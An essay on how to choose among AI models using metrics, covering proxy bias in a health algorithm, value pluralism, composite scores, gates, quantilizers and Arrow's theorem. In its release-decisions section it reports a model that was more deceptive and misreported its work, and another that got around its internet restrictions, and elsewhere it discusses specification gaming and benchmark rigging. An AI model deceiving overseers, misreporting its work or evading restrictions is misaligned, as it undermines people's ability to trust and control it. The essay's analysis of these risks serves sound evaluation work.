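Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to help choose them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used program, which gave each patient a risk score. The program automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for extra care, while those from the 55th to the 96th needed a doctor's input.

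The score predicted a patient's future health costs. Sicker patients usually cost more, and the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had poorer access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. According to Chicago Booth's account of the study, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program identified automatically, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would have raised this to 46.5%.

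A proxy can do this kind of damage even if it correlates almost perfectly with the target. Suppose two groups of the same size are equally sick, but patients in one cost 0.3 standard deviations less at every level of illness. Across all patients, cost and illness correlate at 0.99. Yet a cost cut-off that admits 3% of the higher-cost group admits only about 1.5% of the other.

Jacobs and Wallach use the case to show what tests of validity can reveal. The scores depended on race in a way that medical need didn't, which is a failure of discriminant validity. They also failed to predict health equally well for both groups, which is a failure of predictive validity. Testing the cost predictions on held-out data would have found neither problem.

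The manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, and this score reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, members of the research group describe similar problems in many other algorithms. They call what an algorithm should predict its "ideal target" and what it actually predicts its "actual target".

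Adding more information doesn't necessarily close the gap between cost and need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits this case to examine how the choice of risk factors matters when the target is biased. A fact about a patient can improve predictions of cost while making the ranking by need worse.

US regulation has changed too. According to ACR's *HHS Updates Regulations on Nondiscrimination and Algorithm Use*, a 2024 federal rule required health-care providers to avoid biased decisions when using such tools. A court has since struck down part of the wider rule in a case about gender identity, but the US health department says the rule's core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026).

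### Whose interests a metric counts

Choosing to predict costs was also an ethical choice. It favoured organisations that wanted to control spending over sick people who had trouble getting treatment. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that overemphasising a metric leads to manipulation and short-term thinking, and that the people most affected should help decide what to measure.

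*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) argues that a leaderboard ranking language models by accuracy gives developers no credit for making a model cheaper, fairer or more robust, although the people who use the model may care about all three. A small gain in accuracy can put a model at the top even if most customers couldn't afford to run it.

Two simple summaries of the same results can favour different groups. Suppose a new model formats its answers as elaborate tables. Of 1,000 users, 950 find this slightly better, a gain of 1 unit each. The other 50 use screen readers and find the answers almost unusable, a loss of 20 units each. The new model wins 95% of comparisons, but its average effect is a loss of 0.05 units per user. The win rate ignores how much each person gains or loses, while the average includes this but still lets a large enough benefit to the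 majority outweigh any loss to the 50.

This shows that someone has to defend the metric on ethical as well as statistical grounds, not that every metric is unfair. A judgement made without a metric needs the same defence, because it also gives some people's interests more weight than others'.

### Values without a fixed exchange rate

*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, such as honesty, kindness and freedom, that can't be reduced to one underlying good. A pluralist may doubt that a single score can combine them. In the study by Desai and colleagues, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. To combine the two in one score, someone has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer.

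The exchange rate between extra refusals and dangerous answers needn't be constant. A company might accept many extra refusals to reduce dangerous answers from 5% to 4%, but far fewer to reduce them from 0.02% to 0.01%. A formula can use a varying rate and still produce one score, so the lack of a fixed rate doesn't rule out a single scale.

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a stronger argument. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. If they were exactly equal, even a tiny improvement in one should put him ahead. But a very slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't seem more creative than Michelangelo. Chang concludes that the two can be "on a par", a relation different from better, worse and equal.

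No single set of scores can represent two models that stay on a par after one of them improves slightly. Let *A* be a blunt but candid model, *B* a tactful one, and *A*⁺ a copy of *A* with slightly better grammar. If *A* and *B* are on a par, neither can have the higher score, so *s*(*A*) = *s*(*B*). The better grammar gives *s*(*A*⁺) > *s*(*A*), so *s*(*A*⁺) > *s*(*B*). But if *A*⁺ and *B* are also on a par, *A*⁺ should not score higher than *B*.

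Some philosophers reply that one option is better but people can't tell which, or that "better" is vague in such cases. Either reply would preserve a single scale, or something close to it, in principle, but wouldn't help a team find the right scores. Chang distinguishes *incommensurable* values, which have no common unit, from *incomparable* ones, which can't be compared. Even without a common unit for candor and tact, a candid model is clearly better than a tactful one that gets half its facts wrong. When two candidates are on a par, she thinks people can choose by committing themselves to one of them. For a developer, this would mean deciding what kind of assistant it wants to offer, which a half-point lead wouldn't settle.

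### When the metric replaces the aim

C. Thi Nguyen calls another danger *value capture*. It happens when a person or group with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions by the simpler version instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about steps.

Nguyen also uses the example of US law schools. They used to have different missions, so applicants had to think about which kind of school they wanted. After a magazine began ranking the schools, many applicants simply aimed for the highest-ranked one that would accept them. The ranking was easy to use because it left out the details that mattered to particular people.

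Value capture differs from Goodhart's law in that the score replaces people's original aim, so they have no reason to check whether the two still match. When Goodhart's law applies, people still have that aim and may notice that the score no longer tracks it.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports something similar from interviews with people who worked on ethics inside technology companies. The interviewees described "North Star" metrics, the main numbers a company wants to raise. When these metrics measured engagement, anyone proposing a change that would lower engagement needed irrefutable quantitative evidence. Some interviewees were trying to create fairness metrics because their companies rewarded progress on metrics. A fairness metric could protect fairness, but it could also reduce fairness to whatever the metric measured.

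The interviews don't prove that anyone's values changed. Staff may have followed the metrics because their pay depended on them, and still cared about other things. Nguyen's argument also applies less strongly to a team that uses a score for one decision and keeps discussing what it wants from the model.

### Choosing the "best" embryo

The most direct philosophical debate about a duty to select the best concerns embryos. In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001), Julian Savulescu imagines a couple with two embryos from fertility treatment, one with a predisposition to asthma and one in which tests find nothing wrong. He argues that the couple have good reason to choose the second. More generally, he thinks parents should select the child who, on the available information, can be expected to have the best life, or one at least as good as the others'. He applies this to traits such as intelligence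 as well as to disease, but doesn't think anyone should force parents to comply.

Michael Parker replied in *The best possible child* (2007) that the idea of a best life is too complex to guide parents in choosing an embryo. Lives can be good in different ways, and how well a life goes depends partly on other people and on how someone deals with difficulties. Parker accepts that parents have duties concerning their future children's lives, but not a duty to maximise. A defender of Savulescu could answer that some traits are useful in almost any life. Similarly, almost every user would benefit from a model that invented fewer sources. This answer works for comparing candidates on one trait, but it doesn't help parents or developers when each candidate is better on a different trait.

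Turley and colleagues raised more practical problems in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos* (2021). A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. If the score explains a fraction *R*² of a trait's variation in the population, and predicts as well within families as between them, the best of *n* embryos has an expected advantage over the average embryo of about

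$$m_n\,\sigma\sqrt{R^2/2}.$$

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation in the population, and the 2 is there because embryos from the same parents have about half the population's variance in the score. With five embryos and an *R*² of 5%, the gain is 1.16 × 0.16, or about 0.18 standard deviations. On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15, that is less than 3 points.

Even this may be too optimistic because, as Turley and colleagues point out, the scores often predict less well within families and for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' participants. Capability benchmarks have a similar weakness when developers use them to compare neighbouring checkpoints. Selecting for one trait can also change others, as in animal breeding. For example, genetic variants associated with more education also tend to be associated with a higher risk of bipolar disorder.

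The comparison with AI models fails in several ways. Savulescu is concerned with how good the child's life will be for the child, while developers choose a model to benefit other people. A child from a lower-scoring embryo also can't complain that the parents should have chosen differently, because that child would then never have existed. But a model's users would exist whichever candidate the developer chose, so a poor choice can leave them worse off.

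Developers can also test a candidate model's behaviour directly and withdraw it later, whereas parents have only a genetic prediction and can't reverse their choice. But a company may deploy the same model to millions of users, while one family's choice produces one child. Parker's objection is weaker for a model with a narrow job, such as transcribing speech, because people can agree on what counts as doing it well, and stronger for a general assistant that people use for advice, work and companionship.

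### What the sources recommend

Several of these works give practical advice, but their arguments don't always go far enough to support it.

| Source | Recommendation | Support from its argument |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Wallach | State the assumptions behind a measure and test its validity before using it. | Good, though their examples are known failures, so they can't show how often the tests would give a false alarm. |
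| Bean and colleagues | Define the quality, measure only that, choose representative tasks, explain any reuse of old data, check for leaked questions, report uncertainty, analyse errors and justify the benchmark. | The review shows that many papers omit these steps. It doesn't test whether following them leads to better choices of model. |
| Desai and colleagues | Document what a benchmark should measure and compare its rankings with those of other benchmarks. | Good, as BBQ illustrates, but benchmarks with the same flaw can agree. |
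| Zhu | Test whether benchmarks predict one another as well as whether they form separate groups. | Moderate. The two tests disagreed on one leaderboard, but the gain in prediction was small. |
| Brookings | Define the ideal target and check the score against it for each group of people. | Strong for health care, where a new target reduced the bias. It needs data on the ideal target, which developers often lack. |
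| Thomas and Uminsky | Use several metrics, add qualitative accounts and involve the people affected. | The harms they describe justify caution about one metric, but don't show how to decide when several conflict. |
| Ethayarajh and Jurafsky | Publish more statistics so that each user can make their own ranking. | Good for customers. It does less for people such as hospital patients, who don't choose the software. |

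*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) challenges the advice to use several metrics, because finding even one suitable metric can be hard and people without expertise may misread several that conflict. This is a good reason to limit the number of metrics and explain them, but using a single number would hide the conflict without resolving it.

Turley and colleagues want US regulators to set standards for what companies tell parents about embryo selection, and they call for public debate about further regulation. Their evidence that prediction is weak supports the first proposal well, but whether to restrict embryo selection also depends on values, which prediction studies cannot settle.

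### The case for a single metric

Even if all these objections are right, people may choose worse without a metric. Meehl, who helped develop construct validity, also wrote a 1954 book comparing experts' judgements with simple statistical rules. Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 studies and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only a few studies. People who choose by impression can be tired, inconsistent or biased, and they may not know why they preferred one candidate.

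A metric also leaves a record that others can check. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the hospital program's bias because it gave every patient a score, and the manufacturer could reduce the bias by changing what the program predicted. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would have been much harder. The Brookings article similarly argues that biased algorithms may sometimes be easier to fix than biased people.

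Choosing the metric in advance also limits favouritism. Suppose two candidates are equally good and a manager can choose among five unrelated measures after seeing the results. The manager's favourite has a 97% chance of leading on at least one. If the team has to name one measure before seeing the results, the favourite's chance of leading on it is 50%.

These are strong reasons to write down a rule before seeing the results, but the rule can use several measures. Most of the statistical rules in Meehl's comparison combined several facts about a person. Researchers could also test those rules against a later outcome, such as whether a patient recovered or a student passed. A developer can do this for software repairs by checking whether the repaired program works. For a general assistant, people may disagree about which outcome would show that the developer chose well.

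## Choosing with several scores

A team that fixes its rule before seeing any results still has to decide how the rule will combine the scores. Suppose three release candidates have these scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| Candidate | Tasks | Honesty | Safety | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 60 | 90 | 77.3 |
| B | 78 | 80 | 85 | 81.0 |
| C | 74 | 84 | 92 | 83.3 |

Choosing the best task score gives A, and choosing the best average gives C. If the team first rejects every candidate below 75 on honesty or 80 on safety, and then chooses the best task score among the rest, it gets B. The scores are the same in all three cases, so which model people will use depends on the team's rule.

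### Averages and worst scores

To use a *weighted average*, the team multiplies each candidate's score on every measure by that measure's weight, adds the results and ranks the candidates by the total. The weights determine how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a point of task performance offsets a point of honesty whether the honesty score is 20 or 90, so a great strength on one measure can hide a serious weakness on another.

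Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. The honesty scores above span 24 points, while the task scores span 8 and the safety scores 7, so honesty affects the average the most. If the team rescales each column so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1, C still comes first, but A now beats B by 0.57 to 0.44.

If candidates are ranked by a weighted average of their scores, some balanced candidates can't rank first under any weights. Suppose three models score 90 and 50, 50 and 90, and 65 and 65 on two measures. Whatever the weights, one of the first two will average at least 70, while the third will average 65.

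The *harmonic mean* divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, which makes low scores count for more. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have a plain average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two measures. Here, the harmonic mean gives A 75.1, B 80.9 and C 82.7, so it doesn't change the order. It works only for positive scores with a meaningful zero, because adding ten points to every score can change the ranking.

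A stricter rule ranks each candidate by its *worst score*. B wins, since its lowest score is 78, against 74 for C and 60 for A. Under this rule, a high score on one test can't make up for a low score on another, but the ranking depends heavily on how hard each test is. If a harder honesty test lowered every candidate's honesty score by 20 points, the lowest scores would be 40 for A, 60 for B and 64 for C, and C would win. The ranking by plain average would stay the same.

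### The Pareto set and gates

A team can also start by dropping any candidate that another one beats on every measure. A fourth candidate with scores of 76, 79 and 84 would be dropped because B beats it on all three. The candidates that remain form the *Pareto set*. This method needs no weights or common scale, but it often leaves too many candidates. Here it removes none of A, B and C. With 27 candidates and unrelated scores, about 4 remain on average with two measures, 8 with three and 18 with five.

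A *gate* is a minimum that a candidate must reach on a measure that is not otherwise used to rank it. The team needs a pass mark for each gate and one further measure for ranking the candidates that pass. The result depends on the pass marks much as an average depends on its weights:

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Weights of 50% tasks, 25% honesty, 25% safety | C |
| Weights of 60% tasks, 20% honesty, 20% safety | B |
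| Weights of 70% tasks, 15% honesty, 15% safety | A |
| Gates of 75 on honesty and 80 on safety, then tasks | B |
| Gates of 55 on honesty and 80 on safety, then tasks | A |
| Gates of 75 on honesty and 86 on safety, then tasks | C |
| Gates of 90 on honesty and 80 on safety, then tasks | None |

If honesty and safety equally share the weight not given to tasks, C wins when tasks get less than about 58% of the weight, B wins between about 58% and 65%, and A wins above about 65%.

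The last row shows an advantage of gates. When every candidate is unacceptable, averaging still produces a winner, but with gates all of them can fail, so the team keeps its current model and trains again.

A gate rejects any candidate that misses the pass mark, however narrowly. B passes a safety gate of 85 and fails one of 86, but that one-point difference is smaller than the standard error of B's score, which is about 1.6 points with 500 test questions. A gate also ignores differences above the pass mark, so C gets no credit for being safer than B when both pass.

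### A random pick from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does not always choose the top scorer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the rule, which she called a *quantilizer*. It needs a score and a *base distribution*, which describes how likely each option would be if nobody were trying to maximise the score. The quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution, ranked by score. Taylor was thinking of the actions of a powerful AI system, with a base distribution that might reflect what people usually do. For model selection, the base distribution would be the candidates that a team's training normally produces.

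The rule limits how much harm a misleading score can do. If the base distribution picks option *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer picks it with probability at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden cost of that option, which can't be negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most

$$\sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A random pick from the top 10% by score has at most ten times the expected harm of a random pick from all the options, no matter how badly the score misjudges harm.

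Picking at random from the top scorers helps most against rare candidates with extreme scores. In the earlier example of a rare quirk that raises scores but not quality, the top scorer of 5,000 candidates almost always had the quirk. A random pick from the top 500 had it only about 1% of the time, and the expected gain in quality was about 0.87 standard deviations instead of almost zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point, that choosing at random among good enough options makes extreme ones unlikely to be chosen.

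A team could get the same limit by training only ten candidates and keeping the best, since a flaw can then be at most ten times as likely in the winner as in an ordinary candidate. But the winner would score, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a random pick from the top 10% of a large pool. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilizers are the best strategy under this kind of limit.

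The limit isn't much use if ordinary candidates are already risky. If one in five has a serious flaw, ten times that risk is more than 100%, so the limit rules nothing out. It also weakens with repetition, because three releases that each build on the last can multiply the risk by up to 1,000. With only 27 checkpoints, picking at random from the top three instead of taking the top scorer lowers the expected score from 2.0 standard deviations above average to about 1.6, which gives up a fifth of the expected gain. A few dozen checkpoints are unlikely to include a very rare quirk, so most teams would probably lose more than they gained from the rule.

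Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated games with misleading scores. Quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the score in all three. But copying the human demonstrations did somewhat better in two of the games, and in the third only the strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat copying. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can understate an option's value. If only overstatement is limited, either maximising the score or copying the demonstrations has a better guarantee.

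*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a similar guarantee for an agent that visits every state, then stays in one picked at random from those whose observed reward is above a cut-off. The agent's loss approaches zero as the share of states with corrupted rewards shrinks. Randomness alone is not enough for such a guarantee, because two common ways of adding it to an agent's choices can still favour the state with the highest corrupted reward.

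### Why a composite is still one proxy

A *composite score* combines several measures into one number. Besides the problems its formula introduces, it has all the risks of a single proxy. The winner's curse inflates the top composite score, and selecting by that score can change any quality the formula leaves out.

One problem with combining scores into a composite is that measuring the models more accurately doesn't determine the right weights. If tasks get 60% of the weight and honesty gets 20%, a point on tasks counts as much as three points on honesty. That may be acceptable to someone who runs a coding tool, but it probably shouldn't be to someone who offers medical advice. If both rely on a published composite, they both use the weights its publisher chose.

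Averaging related tests can also count the same ability twice. Suppose a team averages a coding test, a mathematics test and an honesty test, all with the same spread. If the first two correlate at 0.8 and neither correlates with the honesty test, the average correlates at 0.84 with each capability test and only 0.47 with the honesty test. Picking the best of 27 candidates by this average would then raise each capability score by about 1.7 standard deviations and the honesty score by 0.9, though the team gave the three tests equal weight.

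The choice of measures in a combined score can decide which model wins. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) compares its safety training method, SARA, with an earlier one called RECAP, using the harmonic mean of each model's safety, helpfulness and utility scores. On a 14-billion-parameter model, SARA wins by 81.97 to 81.67. In the published results, the safety score is the plain average of eight figures, four of which concern the model's written reasoning or its consistency with the final answer. If the safety score included only the other four, which measure the safety of final answers, RECAP would win by about 82.6 to 82.2.

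Both versions are defensible. The reasoning is worth measuring because a model that plans to help with a harmful request and then refuses may not refuse next time. On a smaller model, SARA ranks first under both versions, mainly because it makes far fewer unnecessary refusals. Under one kind of attack, however, its final answers were safe 97.44% of the time, against 99.40% for RECAP. A customer who cares only about the safety of those answers would choose RECAP, but couldn't work that out from the composite alone.

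Revising a composite can reorder models that haven't changed. If the team dropped the honesty test from the opening example, the averages would become 86 for A, 81.5 for B and 83 for C, taking A from last place to first. Publishers often have good reasons to change a formula, as Artificial Analysis did when it dropped SWE-bench Pro. But scores from the old and new formulas aren't comparable, so comparing two models requires scoring both with the same formula.

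### Diversity against stability

A team might try to avoid arguments about weights by ranking the candidates on each test and combining the rankings. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies his theorem to AI benchmarks, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

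When tasks can rank three or more models in any order, no method of combining those rankings can always satisfy three conditions. The first is that no single task determines the final ranking on its own. The second is that if every task ranks one model above another, the final ranking does too. The third is that the order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding a third model can't change it.

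Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons each model wins across all tasks and opponents, and this breaks the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks. From best to worst, the order is X, Y, Z on four tasks, Y, Z, X on three, and Z, X, Y on two. X and Y each win 10 comparisons, and Z wins 7. Suppose a fourth model, W, comes directly below Y on every task. Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats it on six, so Y moves ahead of X by 19 wins to 16, although the order of X and Y on each task hasn't changed. (The paper prints 17 for X, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

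This happens with real models too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and brevity on each of the 57 MMLU subjects. On world history, adding the weak Llama-2 model dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

Comparing models in pairs and letting a majority of metrics decide each pair avoids this problem, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 subjects, but they searched many combinations of metrics to find them, so cycles may be less common with a typical combination.

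They also identify conditions that rule out cycles. One is that the models can be placed in a line, for instance from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested. It fails for A, B and C because each comes last on one measure. Majority voting still gives a consistent order here, C, A, B, which puts B, the winner under the original gates, last.

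Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of each gap as well as the order. Zhang and Hardt therefore tested averages by replacing part of a task's answer key with random labels. On average, this shrinks the gaps between models on the task without reordering them, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of these changes that reversed the order of the most pairs of models.

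The more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the final ranking was, with a correlation of 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores. On GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, the worst change found reversed the order of about 11% of pairs. On the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard, the worst change reversed 54%, or 13% when every task had to keep at least half of its original labels. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for benchmarks that use win rates, partly because some scores were missing.

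These are worst cases, and an ordinary revision would do less damage. Still, adding different tests brings in new information but also makes the final order depend more on the weights. If all the tests rank the models in the same order, the weights hardly matter, and one test would do. When the tests disagree strongly, a team will learn more from the separate scores than from refining the formula.

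### Release decisions in 2026

After the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used tests of these two problems mainly to track progress.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The model was less prone to "laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over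 safety concerns*).

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. A model that rarely gives up has more chances to cross a boundary. OpenAI's decision worked like a gate, with adequate control as a condition of release. If OpenAI had averaged the two qualities, a large enough gain in persistence could have made up for the loss of control.

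It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had fixed the pass mark beforehand, because Jain described the shortfall without giving scores. The company was also under unusual pressure at the time. It had paused training of its most capable models after another model got around its internet restrictions, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. One launch cancelled under those conditions is weak evidence of how strict the company's ordinary reviews are.

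According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning. This avoids the cost of a new pretraining run, but the next version will need to pass independent tests as well as the ones Astra failed.

### Gaming, false alarms and discretion

Developers can optimize for any published selection rule. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. It assumes that training on a task gives the model the top score on that task and doesn't change its other scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when models were ranked by average score and 22 when they were ranked by win rate. Win rates were therefore harder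 to rig than averages in this analysis, although adding or removing other models can change how two models rank against each other by win rate.

A developer can easily rig a gate by training a model on the test it fails. In the opening example, A fails only on honesty, so training it on that test could take it past both gates and into first place. This is a good reason not to publish the questions or reuse them in training. Ranking by honesty would have the same problem, but a gate at least gives a developer no reason to push the score further once the model has passed.

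A second objection is that a long list of gates will reject good models by accident. If a good candidate has a 5% chance of failing each gate, and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20. The team could require two failures on separate sets of questions before rejecting a candidate, which lowers the chance of rejecting a good one to about 5%. But a bad candidate's chance of passing a gate would rise from 10% to 19%. Longer tests reduce both kinds of error. It also helps to limit gates to problems that would stop a release, and to monitor everything else without a pass mark.

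The third objection is that several scores let people choose whichever model they like. The table of weights and gates supports this, since any of the three candidates can win. Even if the team writes its rule down first, no rule can cover every problem, so testers need some way to act on a concern that no test measures.

A reasonable compromise is to let people block a candidate that passes every gate but never release one that fails any. This limits the harm favouritism can do, because a favourite still has to pass. A manager could still block a favourite's rivals one by one. Anyone who blocks a candidate should therefore have to give a written reason, and the team should check the remaining candidates for the same fault.

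### A procedure for choosing

The following order suits a team choosing a release candidate. A researcher choosing between checkpoints for a small experiment could skip most of it.

1. Write down what the model is for, who will use it and what would make it unacceptable. Do this before anyone has seen a score.
2. Choose a measure for each quality that matters, and check that it measures what its name suggests. If two tests nearly always agree, drop one or have them share a weight.
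3. Set the gates, the measure for ranking and a fallback in case nothing passes, which will usually be the current model. Allow for noise. If honesty must be at least 75 and the standard error is 2 points, a pass mark of 78 gives a candidate whose true score is 75 only about a 7% chance of passing.
4. Set aside fresh questions for the final check, including an alignment test that played no part in training. Decide who may block a release.
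5. Test every candidate in the same harness with the same settings. Remove those that fail a gate, then rank the rest.
6. Look at the size of the lead. If it is within the error of the difference, treat the leading candidates as tied and choose the cheapest to run, or the last checkpoint if they come from one run.
7. Change the weights and pass marks slightly. If the winner changes, have people who know the intended work compare the leading candidates directly, without knowing which is which.
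8. Run the final check once on the winner, and have testers use it at length for real work. If it fails, go back to the fallback or train again. Don't try the runner-up on the same questions.
9. Release the model to a small group first, and keep the old version ready to restore. Watch for complaints and for changes in qualities that had no score, comparing the new model with versions from several releases ago as well as with the last one. When a new problem appears, add a test for it before the next round begins.
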